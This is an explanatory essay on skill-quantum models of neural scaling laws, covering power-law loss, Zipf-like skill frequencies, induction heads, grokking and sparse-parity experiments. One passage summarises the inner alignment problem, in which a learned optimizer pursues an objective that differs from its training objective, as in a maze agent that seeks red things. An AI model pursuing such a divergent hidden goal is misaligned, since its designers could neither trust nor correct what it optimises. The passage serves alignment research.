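# Skill-quantum models of neural scaling, and whether large networks are collections of heuristics

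## Smooth scaling, sudden abilities, and two pictures of what a network contains

Neural scaling laws describe how a neural network's error falls with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more data or more training. Averaged over many predictions, the error falls smoothly. But a network often fails at a particular task across a long range of sizes, or through much of its training, and then starts to succeed within a short span. Skill-quantum models try to explain both facts by assuming that a network learns many separate skills, each either present or absent, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. The best-known version comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which calls the skills "quanta", a word borrowed from physics.

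These models also bear on whether a capable network is a very large collection of narrow rules that happen to cover most of what people ask of it, or whether it contains some general procedure for working out answers. A theory that explains all performance in terms of separate small skills seems at first to support the first view.

### Loss, and the curve it follows

Most of the evidence comes from language models. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they are trained to predict the next token in a vast body of text that has been split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

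Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, five bits if it was 1/32, ten bits if it was 1/1024, and zero if it was 1. Researchers usually report the average over many tokens, which hides how widely the losses vary. In the Pythia family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common, while tokens with losses of roughly five to ten bits dominated the average.

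No model can bring the average to zero, because text is partly unpredictable: nothing in "she ordered the" settles what she ordered. The floor that remains even for a perfect predictor is the entropy of the text, and everything above it is the reducible loss. In a scaling law, the reducible loss falls as a power of scale. For a model with N parameters,

$$L(N) = E + A\,N^{-\alpha_N},$$

where E is the floor, A is a constant and α_N is the scaling exponent. Doubling N multiplies the reducible part by the same factor, 2 to the power −α_N, wherever one starts. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, L − E is therefore a straight line with slope −α_N. The total loss L looks straight only while it is far above the floor; further along, it bends and levels off at E. Data and training steps have exponents of their own, α_D and α_S.

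Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers (the network design behind most language models) with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with exponent 0.076, and as a power of the amount of data, with exponent 0.095. With plentiful data, doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,100 times the parameters (2 to the power 1/0.076). With a large enough model, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data (2 to the power 1/0.095).

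Those two figures treat the whole loss as reducible. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in the range they tested and fitted no floor, though they noted that the curves must level off eventually because language has non-zero entropy. Leaving out a floor makes the exponent look smaller than it is. For example, where the floor makes up half of the loss, a measured slope of 0.076 corresponds to an exponent of 0.152 for the reducible part, and halving that part takes about 96 times the parameters instead of 9,100 times. Anyone who tests a theory against a published exponent has to check whether the fit included a floor.

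As *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recounts, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) later trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that did include a floor, along with one power-law term for parameters and another for data. The 2022 paper also overturned the 2020 advice to spend most extra computation on bigger models, and recommended doubling the training tokens with every doubling of model size. The formula describes the runs behind it well but extrapolates less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports poor predictions when the largest test run used fifty times the computation of the largest run in the fit.

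Loss has recently become a matter of policy too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI proposed that competing developers use perplexity as a shared yardstick, and published OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity is two raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a loss of three bits is a perplexity of eight, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Using those figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025. But they plotted loss against calendar time, so extra resources or better methods could steepen the curve without any change in a scaling law. Kaplan, the 2020 paper's first author, now at Anthropic, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026)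 agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Theories of pretraining loss also leave out this stage.

### Unequal frequencies

Kaplan and colleagues listed first among their caveats that they had no theory to explain why scaling follows a power law with these exponents. Six years later, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) said that no existing theory predicted the exponents for any modern language model, and then offered one for scaling with data. Part of the answer may lie in the text itself, because some things in it appear far more often than others.

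Under Zipf's law, the oldest statement of this pattern, the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so the tenth word appears about a tenth as often as the first. In an idealized vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the law exactly, the ten most common words would make up about 26% of running text, and the 49,000 words beyond the first thousand would still make up about a third. Real texts follow the law only loosely. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) treats it as a stylized fact and lists departures from it, such as rank-frequency plots that break into two regimes. Skill-quantum models rank skills in the same way, but they make the frequency of the k-th skill proportional to k^-(alpha+1), with alpha above zero, because the frequencies in an infinite list can add up to one only if they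 fall faster than 1/k.

Dębowski illustrates the link to loss with a toy text. Each token gives the number of a yes-or-no fact and its answer. There are infinitely many facts, and their frequencies follow a Zipf-like distribution, so some come up constantly and others almost never. A predictor can give the answer to fact 812 with no loss if that fact has already appeared, but otherwise it must guess, which adds one bit of loss. After a long stretch of text, only the rare facts still add to the loss, and their combined frequency shrinks as a power of the amount of text read. Dębowski proves that a power law in the loss follows from Zipf's law for a much wider class of texts, under assumptions that may or may not hold for real language.

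### A sudden change during training

Emergence is a sharp rise in performance on a task at some scale or at some point in training. Induction heads are a well-studied example. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer, at each position in a text, fetch information from earlier positions. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated sequences. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

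Olsson, Elhage and colleagues describe the circuit behind this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation, and this one needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position information about the token just before it. The later head uses this information to find a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. A standard one-layer transformer has no earlier head to provide this information, and Olsson and colleagues found that such models never form induction heads.

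"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much easier the 500th token of a passage was to predict than the 50th, which shows how well a model uses the preceding text. The advantage was below 0.22 bits until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It reached roughly 0.58 bits by about 5 billion and stayed there, with nearly the same value for models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

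In small models the link is causal. Deleting the induction heads removed much of the advantage, and in models built only from attention layers it removed almost all of it. One-layer models also gained the ability when their design was changed to let them match on the preceding token. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, some based on 15 snapshots of a training run, and they acknowledge that another change at the same moment could have caused both effects. Smaller controlled studies fit the basic picture. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on an artificial task fell abruptly to nearly zero just as induction circuits formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square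 of the length of the text the model reads at once, so the timing of an abrupt change appears to be predictable in at least some cases.

All of this is a small bump on the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues add that many behaviours people find interesting, such as the emergence of arithmetic, would be microscopic on that curve. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes, much as steady economic growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it.

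Averaging alone does not explain smooth scaling. Ten jumps of arbitrary size add up to a staircase. A straight line on logarithmic axes, across several orders of magnitude, requires a great many jumps whose sizes and order follow some pattern, and that pattern needs explaining. Alternatively, most learning may be gradual. Induction heads would then be an exception, and some other reported jumps would result from how researchers score the tests.

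### Heuristics and general search

Knowing whether learning comes in jumps doesn't tell us what kind of thing a network learns. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of finding a way through a maze. A network could store a list of turns, such as left, left, right, straight on, right. That list is a heuristic, a narrow rule that gives useful answers in a limited range of cases, here a single maze. Or the network could start at the entrance, extend every route by one square, drop any route that leads to a square already reached, and repeat until a route arrives at the exit.

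Both methods solve the training maze perfectly. If a wall blocks one corridor on the stored route, the list fails, while the second method finds another way if there is one. The second method also works outside mazes. It needs a starting state, a set of allowed moves and a test for success, so the same steps can solve a sliding-tile puzzle or plan a journey with connecting flights. General search is a procedure of this sort inside a network. It generates and compares candidate answers or plans, and it works across many kinds of problem. Search takes more computation on every run than following a stored list, so practical search programs use heuristics to reduce it, such as first trying the routes that point towards the exit. A network could well contain both heuristics and general search. An induction head is a broad heuristic, because it works for any pair of tokens but doesn't compare alternative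 plans.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have reason to ask which of the two a trained network contains. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. One worry is that training could produce an optimizer unintentionally. Another, called the inner alignment problem, is that the optimizer's objective could differ from the one used in training. An agent trained in mazes where every door was red might have learned to seek red things, and in a maze with blue doors it would then navigate skilfully to the wrong objects, whereas an agent with a stored list of turns would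 just get lost. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many models of 2019 were networks of "highly-tuned heuristics", since their builders used far more computation to train them than to run them. They expected search to become more advantageous as tasks grew more varied.

Three views of scaling bear on which picture is right. In the first, a larger network has more separate skills, and the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. In the second, scale gradually improves a single approximation everywhere, which makes the curve smooth. In the third, skills depend on other skills, so an ability that needs several of them can appear late and abruptly even when the network learned each skill gradually.

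## The first view: scaling adds separate skills

### A learner that only memorizes

The simplest model of this kind, from Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), contains no neural network. Hutter wanted to explain why error so often falls as a small power of the amount of data. If a learner has a fixed number of unknown quantities to estimate, standard statistics predicts that its error after n examples shrinks as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), depending on how error is measured. Researchers had reported slower declines for neural networks, with exponents below 1/2. Hutter conjectured that real data are too complex to be described by any fixed number of quantities, so a learner always has something new to learn.

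In Hutter's model, the data are drawn from an infinite list of features, each with a fixed label. The features could be words, for example, labeled as nouns or not. Each example is one feature and its label, and feature i appears with probability θ_i, regardless of earlier examples. The learner stores every pair it sees, so it labels a feature correctly if it has seen it before and makes an error otherwise. It cannot generalize, so seeing "cat" does not help it label "cats".

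The learner errs on feature i only if that feature was missing from all n earlier examples, which has probability (1−θ_i)^n, and then comes up next, which has probability θ_i. The expected error is the sum over all features:

$$E_n=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\theta_i\,(1-\theta_i)^n.$$

A feature that makes up 1% of the data adds 0.01 to this sum at the start and almost nothing after 1,000 examples. A feature that appears once in a million examples still adds nearly one millionth at that point. As n grows, increasingly rare features account for the remaining error.

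How quickly the error falls therefore depends on how much probability the rare features hold between them. Suppose the features follow a Zipf-like law, with θ_i proportional to i^−(α+1). After n examples the learner has probably met the features with θ_i well above 1/n, and has probably missed those well below. The boundary lies where i^−(α+1) is about 1/n, which puts it near i = n^(1/(α+1)). The features beyond a boundary i have a combined probability proportional to i^−α. Putting the boundary into that expression gives

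$$E_n \propto n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Hutter's fuller calculation replaces the sum with an integral and gives the same exponent, along with the constant in front of it. When alpha is 1, the error is about 0.89 n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. When alpha is 0.1, the exponent is 1/11, or about 0.091, and halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data. This exponent is close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured for scaling with data.

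Distributions other than Zipf's law can also produce a power law in the error. If the feature probabilities fall exponentially, so that each feature is rarer than the last by a constant factor, the error still falls as a power of n, but the exponent is 1. With even more lopsided distributions, the error keeps returning to about 1/n as n grows, as long as infinitely many features have some chance of appearing. The error falls exponentially only if the number of features is finite. With m equally common features, for example, it is (1−1/m)^n. A power law in the error is therefore weak evidence about the data. The small exponent does suggest something like Zipf's law, but only if the rest of the model is right. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes the mainstream view as tracing scaling laws to power laws in the data, and contrasts this with newer work that derives scaling laws from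 data with no power law.

Hutter also tried the learner on real text, the first 20,469 words of a book. The learning curve followed a power law reasonably well for a while, then dropped faster because the text's vocabulary was finite and the learner began to run out of new words.

Hutter described the model as "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" and did not know whether the formula α/(1+α) would hold outside it. The model leaves out network size, and it memorizes features, whereas real networks generalize. Hutter saw a way to extend it by dividing all possible inputs into cells, so that whatever handles one input in a cell handles the rest. A learner that generalized within cells would have the same learning curve as one that memorizes features, provided the cells stayed fixed however much data the learner had. But Hutter thought it more plausible that the useful division would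 change with the amount of data, which would alter the scaling.

### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues' quanta are in effect fixed cells of this kind. Dębowski points out that Hutter's paper and theirs analyse the same random process, the text of numbered yes-or-no facts described earlier, which Dębowski had published years before either paper. Michaud and colleagues added an interpretation in terms of neural networks, and with it a treatment of parameters and training time.

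"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" defines a quantum as an indivisible computational module that supplies a basic skill, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. One candidate is the skill of continuing a numerical sequence. The paper also gives the example of the text "2534 + 7261 =". A network could not store the answers to all such sums, so it needs some way of adding if it is to predict the next token well across many of them.

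Their theory rests on three hypotheses:

- **Discreteness.** Many natural prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
- **A common order.** Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them all in a single quanta sequence. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and scaling lets them get further along it.
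- **Power-law use.** The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

The common order makes the theory simple because one number, n, describes a whole network. Two networks with the same loss would have the same skills, whatever their designs, and a larger network would have all the skills of a smaller one plus the next ones in the sequence.

### From skills to loss

Let p_k be the use frequency of the k-th quantum, the share of predictions that it helps:

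$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}.$$

The denominator, the Riemann zeta function, is just the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, and it makes the shares add up to one. Now suppose that on the predictions that use quantum k, the average loss is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A network with the first n quanta has loss a on the predictions those quanta serve and loss b on all others, so its average loss is

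$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n}p_k + b\sum_{k>n}p_k = a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k .$$

Only the last sum depends on n. For large n an integral approximates it well:

$$\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk=\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)} .$$

The result is a floor plus a power law,

$$L_n\approx a+C\,n^{-\alpha},\qquad C=\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)} .$$

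The exponent drops from α+1 to α because the loss depends on all the missing quanta together, and the sum of the terms k^−(α+1) from k = n onward is roughly proportional to n^−α.

Equal benefit is a strong assumption, and Michaud and colleagues also considered other cases. If the starting loss varies from quantum to quantum but the improvement stays the same, the power law still holds. If the network starts out knowing only how common each token is, rare tokens have a higher initial loss, −log p_k, and learning the quantum brings it to zero. The reducible loss is then n^−α multiplied by a constant plus a term in log n. They note that the logarithm stops mattering when n is very large, but for a small alpha, n has to be enormous. With alpha at 0.083, the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes is only about 0.048 at a million quanta and 0.055 at a billion. Estimating alpha from the slope would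 therefore give not much more than half the true value.

The quanta sequence ranks quanta by how much they reduce average loss, which is use frequency multiplied by benefit. This ranking can differ from a ranking by frequency alone when the benefits are unequal.

### From skills to parameters, data and training time

Nobody sets n directly. To turn the result into a scaling law, one has to say how many quanta a given resource buys.

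For parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same capacity, say c parameters. A network with N parameters, with enough data and training, then has room for about N/c quanta. Replacing n by N/c in the formula leaves a reducible loss proportional to N^−α, so

$$\alpha_N=\alpha .$$

For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once its training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A set of D examples contains about D·p_k uses of quantum k. The last quantum that the network learns is therefore the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), this gives n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)):

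$$\alpha_D=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} .$$

This is the same exponent as Hutter's, whose learner is the case τ = 1, in which one example is enough. Raising the threshold multiplies the data needed for any given loss by a constant and doesn't change the exponent, but it makes each skill arrive more abruptly. With τ = 1, the chance that the learner has met a particular feature rises from 10% to 90% as the data grow about 22-fold. With τ = 100, the chance that the training set contains enough examples rises by the same amount as the data grow only about 1.3-fold. Michaud and colleagues point out that a high threshold also makes the whole curve less noisy, because luck has less influence over which quanta are learned. The threshold must therefore be well above one for a single ability to jump sharply as data increase, which is half of what the theory is meant to explain.

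The threshold argument suits a network that goes over a fixed training set many times. Language models have more often seen most of their data once, in which case training time may be the limit. Michaud and colleagues assume here that the number of steps needed to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/p_k. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T·n^(α+1), so S steps are enough for about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The exponent comes out the same as for data:

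$$\alpha_S=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} .$$

Michaud and colleagues offered the 1/p_k rule as a plausible guess about the sizes of gradients, the signals used to adjust each parameter during training. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive it from an approximation to gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Each step follows the average gradient over all examples. If one example in a million needs a missing quantum, only a millionth of that average pushes the parameters towards it. The time to learn a quantum is then its difficulty divided by its use frequency, which they call "demand". If all quanta are equally difficult, this gives the 1/p_k rule. They also allow rarer quanta to need more parameters or more examples, which lowers the exponents. If these requirements are the same for all quanta, the exponents are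 again α and α/(1+α).

On this theory, α_D is always smaller than α_N. Learning ten times as many quanta takes ten times the parameters but 10^(α+1) times the data, because the last quantum learned is rarer by that same factor. The gap between the exponents is tiny when α is small. Dębowski proves a one-sided version for a wider class of texts, measuring model size by the information a model holds. In his version, the same two expressions are upper limits on the exponents, so the loss may fall more slowly than the quanta derivation predicts, but not faster.

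All three derivations treat one resource as scarce and the rest as plentiful. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, and developers can trade model size against data to some extent. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the derivations, in which the scarcer of parameters and data alone determines n when both are limited. Michaud and colleagues list this mismatch among the weaknesses of their model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds a joint law for parameters and data in which the two limits blend smoothly, but acknowledges that the separate derivations do not determine a unique joint law and presents its own as an interpolation between them.

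### What a small alpha implies

For the first six models of the Pythia family, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083. Taking that as alpha shows how long the tail of rare skills would have to be. The share of skill uses that a network with n quanta leaves unserved is the tail sum from the loss derivation,

$$\frac{n^{-0.083}}{0.083\times\zeta(1.083)} .$$

ζ(1.083) is about 12.63, so the denominator is 0.083 × 12.63 = 1.048. For a million quanta, n^−0.083 is 0.318, and dividing by 1.048 gives 0.30. For a billion, n^−0.083 is 0.179, which gives 0.17. About 30% of all skill uses therefore fall outside the first million quanta, and about 17% fall outside the first billion. In the basic model, these are also the shares of the reducible loss that remain, relative to the loss of a network that has learned nothing.

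The two added columns in the table show how often the last quantum in each row comes up and how large a training set must be, in tokens, to contain 100 uses of it. The threshold of 100 is only for illustration.

| Quanta learned | Skill uses still unserved | The last quantum helps one prediction in | Tokens needed for 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 54% | 22 thousand | 2.2 million |
| 1 million | 30% | 40 million | 4 billion |
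| 1 billion | 17% | 71 billion | 7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 10% | 125 trillion | 12,500 trillion |

The first ten quanta would serve about 21% of uses, and the next 990 another 25%. After that, each halving of the share of uses still unserved would take about 4,200 times as many quanta. If each quantum took a thousand parameters (again an invented figure), a billion-parameter model would have room for the first million quanta, and a trillion-parameter model for the first billion.

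These numbers are very sensitive to alpha. If a fit that allowed for a floor doubled the exponent to 0.166, the first million quanta would leave only about 9% of uses uncovered, and the first billion about 3%. With either exponent, a network would keep gaining from skills that very few predictions need. That would explain why larger models keep improving without any new kind of learning. It also makes the theory hard to test directly, because most of the skills it postulates are too rare for anyone to list.

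### What the derivation takes for granted

The sum over quanta above assumes that predictions are monogenic, meaning that each depends on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues borrowed the term from genetics, where a single gene causes a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis. However, they think most predictions in natural language are polygenic, meaning that each depends on several quanta.

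A prediction can draw on several quanta without changing the scaling exponent, as long as their benefits add up. Suppose a prediction draws on four quanta, and each lowers the loss by a fixed amount whether or not the others are present. The average reduction from quantum k is still its use frequency times its benefit, and the tail sum gives the same exponent. The only change is that the use frequencies now add up to more than one. This calculation fails if the quanta depend on each other. If a prediction improves only when the network has all four, the three common quanta can be useless until the network learns the rare one, and no quantum has a separate benefit to put into the formula.

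The basic model separately assumes that quanta are learned independently. Their order depends only on usefulness, so no quantum has to be learned before another or makes another easier to learn. Under this assumption, addition would be no easier to learn for a network that already recognizes digits. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy of dependencies among quanta might make more sense.

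They call discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption", and suggest that a smooth underlying process might explain smooth scaling more simply. The power law doesn't need discreteness. Suppose the loss on every skill declines gradually, along the same curve, as the number of examples that use the skill grows. Rare skills would then trail behind common ones on that curve, and the total loss would still fall as D^(−α/(1+α)), as long as the loss on a single skill falls faster than the total does. In Hutter's sum, the expected error on each feature already declines gradually instead of vanishing at a set point. The power law comes from having separate skills that differ greatly in how often they are used. A straight line on logarithmic axes therefore can't show that networks learn in jumps, and evidence for jumps has to come from individual skills.

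Networks of different sizes also may not learn the quanta in the same order. Michaud and colleagues mention the possibility that scaling "totally changes what networks learn". A large network might use one general method for a family of cases that a small network handles with a dozen special rules. The list of quanta would then depend on the size of the network, so there would be no fixed sequence. Hutter suspected something similar of the cells.

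### Why its holders find it plausible

Michaud and colleagues drew the idea that learning comes in discrete pieces partly from the work on induction heads, but more from a conjecture about phase changes. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) studied grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts to get unseen ones right. They use "phase change" for a loss curve that stays nearly flat, drops fast and levels off again. They saw such curves in several small tasks, including five-digit addition. One task required ten separate rules of the form "if 14 appeared earlier, answer 14", and each rule went through its own phase change.

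Nanda and Lieberum start by asking how training can build a circuit whose parts are useful only together, such as the two heads of an induction circuit. In one of their tasks, the tokens are random except for a repeated stretch, so neither head can lower the loss without the other, yet the circuit still forms. They suggest that a randomly initialized network already contains weak, crude versions of the parts. While all the parts are crude, improving any one of them helps very little, so learning is slow. As each part gets better, improving the others lowers the loss more, so progress speeds up until the circuit is complete.

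If most of what a network does comes from circuits like this, phase changes should be everywhere. A large model's smooth loss curve would be the sum of many small phase changes at different times, and scaling laws might follow from the statistics of circuits. Nanda and Lieberum labelled this part of the post speculation. The argument gives a reason to expect jumps in skills that need several parts to work together, but it doesn't apply to isolated facts, which also count as quanta. Nanda guessed in a comment under the post that memorization is not discrete, and that a network with more parameters would remember every example a little better instead of remembering some perfectly and others not at all. Hutter's learner, by contrast, memorizes one complete item at a time.

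The theory is also attractive because it would make networks easier to understand. If it is correct, Michaud and colleagues write, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta. Researchers might then translate each quantum into something like computer code, study the code, and eventually run it in place of the network. They compare this to *The Society of Mind*, in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described a mind as a large number of "agents" that are each mindless on their own. They also hope for something like statistical physics, with quanta as a middle level between single parameters and overall performance. Their definition of a quantum is looser than the comparison with Minsky suggests, because any module that carries out an algorithm qualifies, and the derivation doesn't limit how general that algorithm can be.

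## A constructed task that scales as the first view predicts

Nobody can list the quanta of natural language or count how often each one helps a prediction. Michaud and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset, multitask sparse parity, in which they chose the skills and their frequencies, and trained ordinary networks on it. The dataset consists of many small puzzles of the same kind.

### A puzzle with hidden positions

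The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. In a sparse parity puzzle, only a few positions count, and the learner isn't told which. Suppose the string is 1011001011 and the positions that count are 2, 4 and 7. Those bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. Changing the fourth bit would change the answer to 1, while changing the fifth would make no difference. The learner must work out the rule from many random strings and their answers.

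A learner that had found positions 2 and 4 but not 7 would still be right only half the time, because the seventh bit is as likely to flip the answer as to leave it unchanged. Every wrong set of positions does equally badly, so a set that is nearly right is no more accurate than a random guess. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, describe the problem as statistically easy but computationally hard. With 100 bits and three hidden positions there are 161,700 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. A program that checked every set against 25 examples would almost always find the right one. Gradient descent needs far more examples, and its loss typically stays flat for a long time before it drops.

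### Five hundred puzzles at once

In the multitask version, each input consists of control bits followed by task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position indicates which puzzle applies. The task bits hold the string. With three puzzles, an input might be 010 followed by 1011001011. The second puzzle then applies, and if it uses positions 2, 4 and 7, the answer is again 0. With 001 in front of the same task bits, the third puzzle applies, and if it uses positions 1, 5 and 8, the answer is 1. Each answer depends on only one skill, so every prediction is monogenic.

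The main experiment had 500 puzzles and 100 task bits, with three randomly chosen positions per puzzle. Puzzle i appeared with a probability proportional to i^−1.4, so alpha was 0.4. The most common puzzle then accounts for about 35% of inputs, and the rarest for about one in 17,000. A network can do no better on an unlearned puzzle than assign both answers a probability of 1/2, for a loss of one bit, while its loss on a learned puzzle is near zero. The mean loss in bits should therefore equal the combined frequency of the unlearned puzzles, which is about 0.27 when the ten most common puzzles are learned and 0.065 when the first hundred are.

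Michaud and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer. To study parameters, they varied the layer's width from 10 to 500 units and drew fresh data throughout. To study training time, they followed single runs of up to 200,000 steps, with 20,000 examples per step. To study data, they trained a wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded its lowest test loss. On average, the rarest puzzle appears less than once in the smallest set and about 290 times in the largest.

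In all three cases the mean loss fell roughly as a power law. The loss on each individual puzzle stayed near one bit and then dropped towards zero, and common puzzles generally dropped before rare ones. The order was noisier when width varied, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which puzzles it learns. The data experiments avoided this noise by using the same starting values throughout. Minniti and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026 with 64 puzzles of two positions each. The fall in the mean loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median puzzle. The rank correlation between a puzzle's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect ordering.

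Michaud and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The networks were not forced to learn the puzzles at separate times or in order of frequency, so it does show that ordinary training can turn many jumps into a smooth power law when the data have the right structure. But the experimenters supplied that structure. They imposed a power law on the puzzles' frequencies, made the puzzles equally hard, labelled every input with the skill it needs, and chose puzzles in which half a solution does not lower the loss. Text has no such labels, and half a solution often helps, because a network that can tell only that the next word is a noun already has a lower loss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the skills behind language arrive in jumps. Michaud and colleagues themselves note that language models' losses on single tokens, unlike losses on the puzzles, do not fall into two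 groups, learned and unlearned. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) also objects that the puzzles are independent, and replaces them with puzzles that share parts.

### Exponents that miss the formula

The theory also predicts how steep the curves should be, with mixed results. For training time with alpha at 0.4, the formula α/(1+α) gives 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Part of the reason is that the time needed to learn a puzzle grew as its frequency to the power −0.81, rather than the −1 the theory assumes, so the network learned rare puzzles earlier than expected. Putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35.

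The length of the list probably matters too. The formula assumes infinitely many increasingly rare skills, but this list has only 500 puzzles, so the unlearned share shrinks faster as the network nears the end. Going from 10 learned puzzles to 100 would divide the loss by 2.5 if the list were infinite, but with 500 puzzles it divides the loss by about 4.

The data exponent was also well above the formula's prediction when alpha was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened because they stopped at the lowest mean test loss, before the networks had learned some of the puzzles. When they also counted the puzzles learned after that point, the number grew with training set size roughly as predicted. The parameter exponent was below alpha when alpha was small and above it when alpha was large. The finite list of puzzles can't explain the low exponents, since it makes the curves steeper.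 A network's width may affect how well it trains as well as how much it can hold.

The training procedure also affects the exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reran the task with different settings of Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into parameter changes. Making Adam forget past gradients sooner lowered the parameter exponent, and none of the settings produced exponents that matched the simple relations to alpha exactly.

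These deviations matter for anyone who wants to estimate alpha from a scaling curve. Applying the formula to the measured 0.45 gives an alpha of 0.82, about twice the true value, even though the dataset was built to satisfy the theory.

### A version that can be solved exactly

The quantization model assumes that networks learn skills abruptly but does not derive this from how networks train. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derive it for a simplified learner on the same task.

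They represent each puzzle by a skill function g_k. On inputs where control bit k is on, g_k equals the correct parity, written as +1 or −1, and on all other inputs it is zero. Any two skill functions are orthogonal: at least one of them is zero on every input, so they never overlap. The learner has these functions built in and only has to give each one the right strength:

$$f=\sum_k a_k\,b_k\,g_k .$$

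The two parameters a_k and b_k stand for two layers of a network, whose effects multiply. Their product R_k = a_k b_k is the strength of skill k, and it must grow from nearly zero to a target value S. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, each skill has a loss of (S−R_k)²/2. Because the functions never overlap, the equations for different skills separate, and for equal starting values of a_k and b_k gradient descent gives

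$$\frac{dR_k}{dt}=2\eta\,p_k\,R_k\,(S-R_k),$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The factor R_k keeps growth slow while the skill is weak, and the factor S − R_k slows it again near the end. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S T}} .$$

If each skill had a single parameter instead of a product of two, its strength would grow fastest at the start, with no plateau. The delay in this model therefore comes from multiplying the layers together. The frequency p_k only stretches the curve in time, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to go through the same stages. This is the 1/p_k rule that Michaud and colleagues had offered as a guess.

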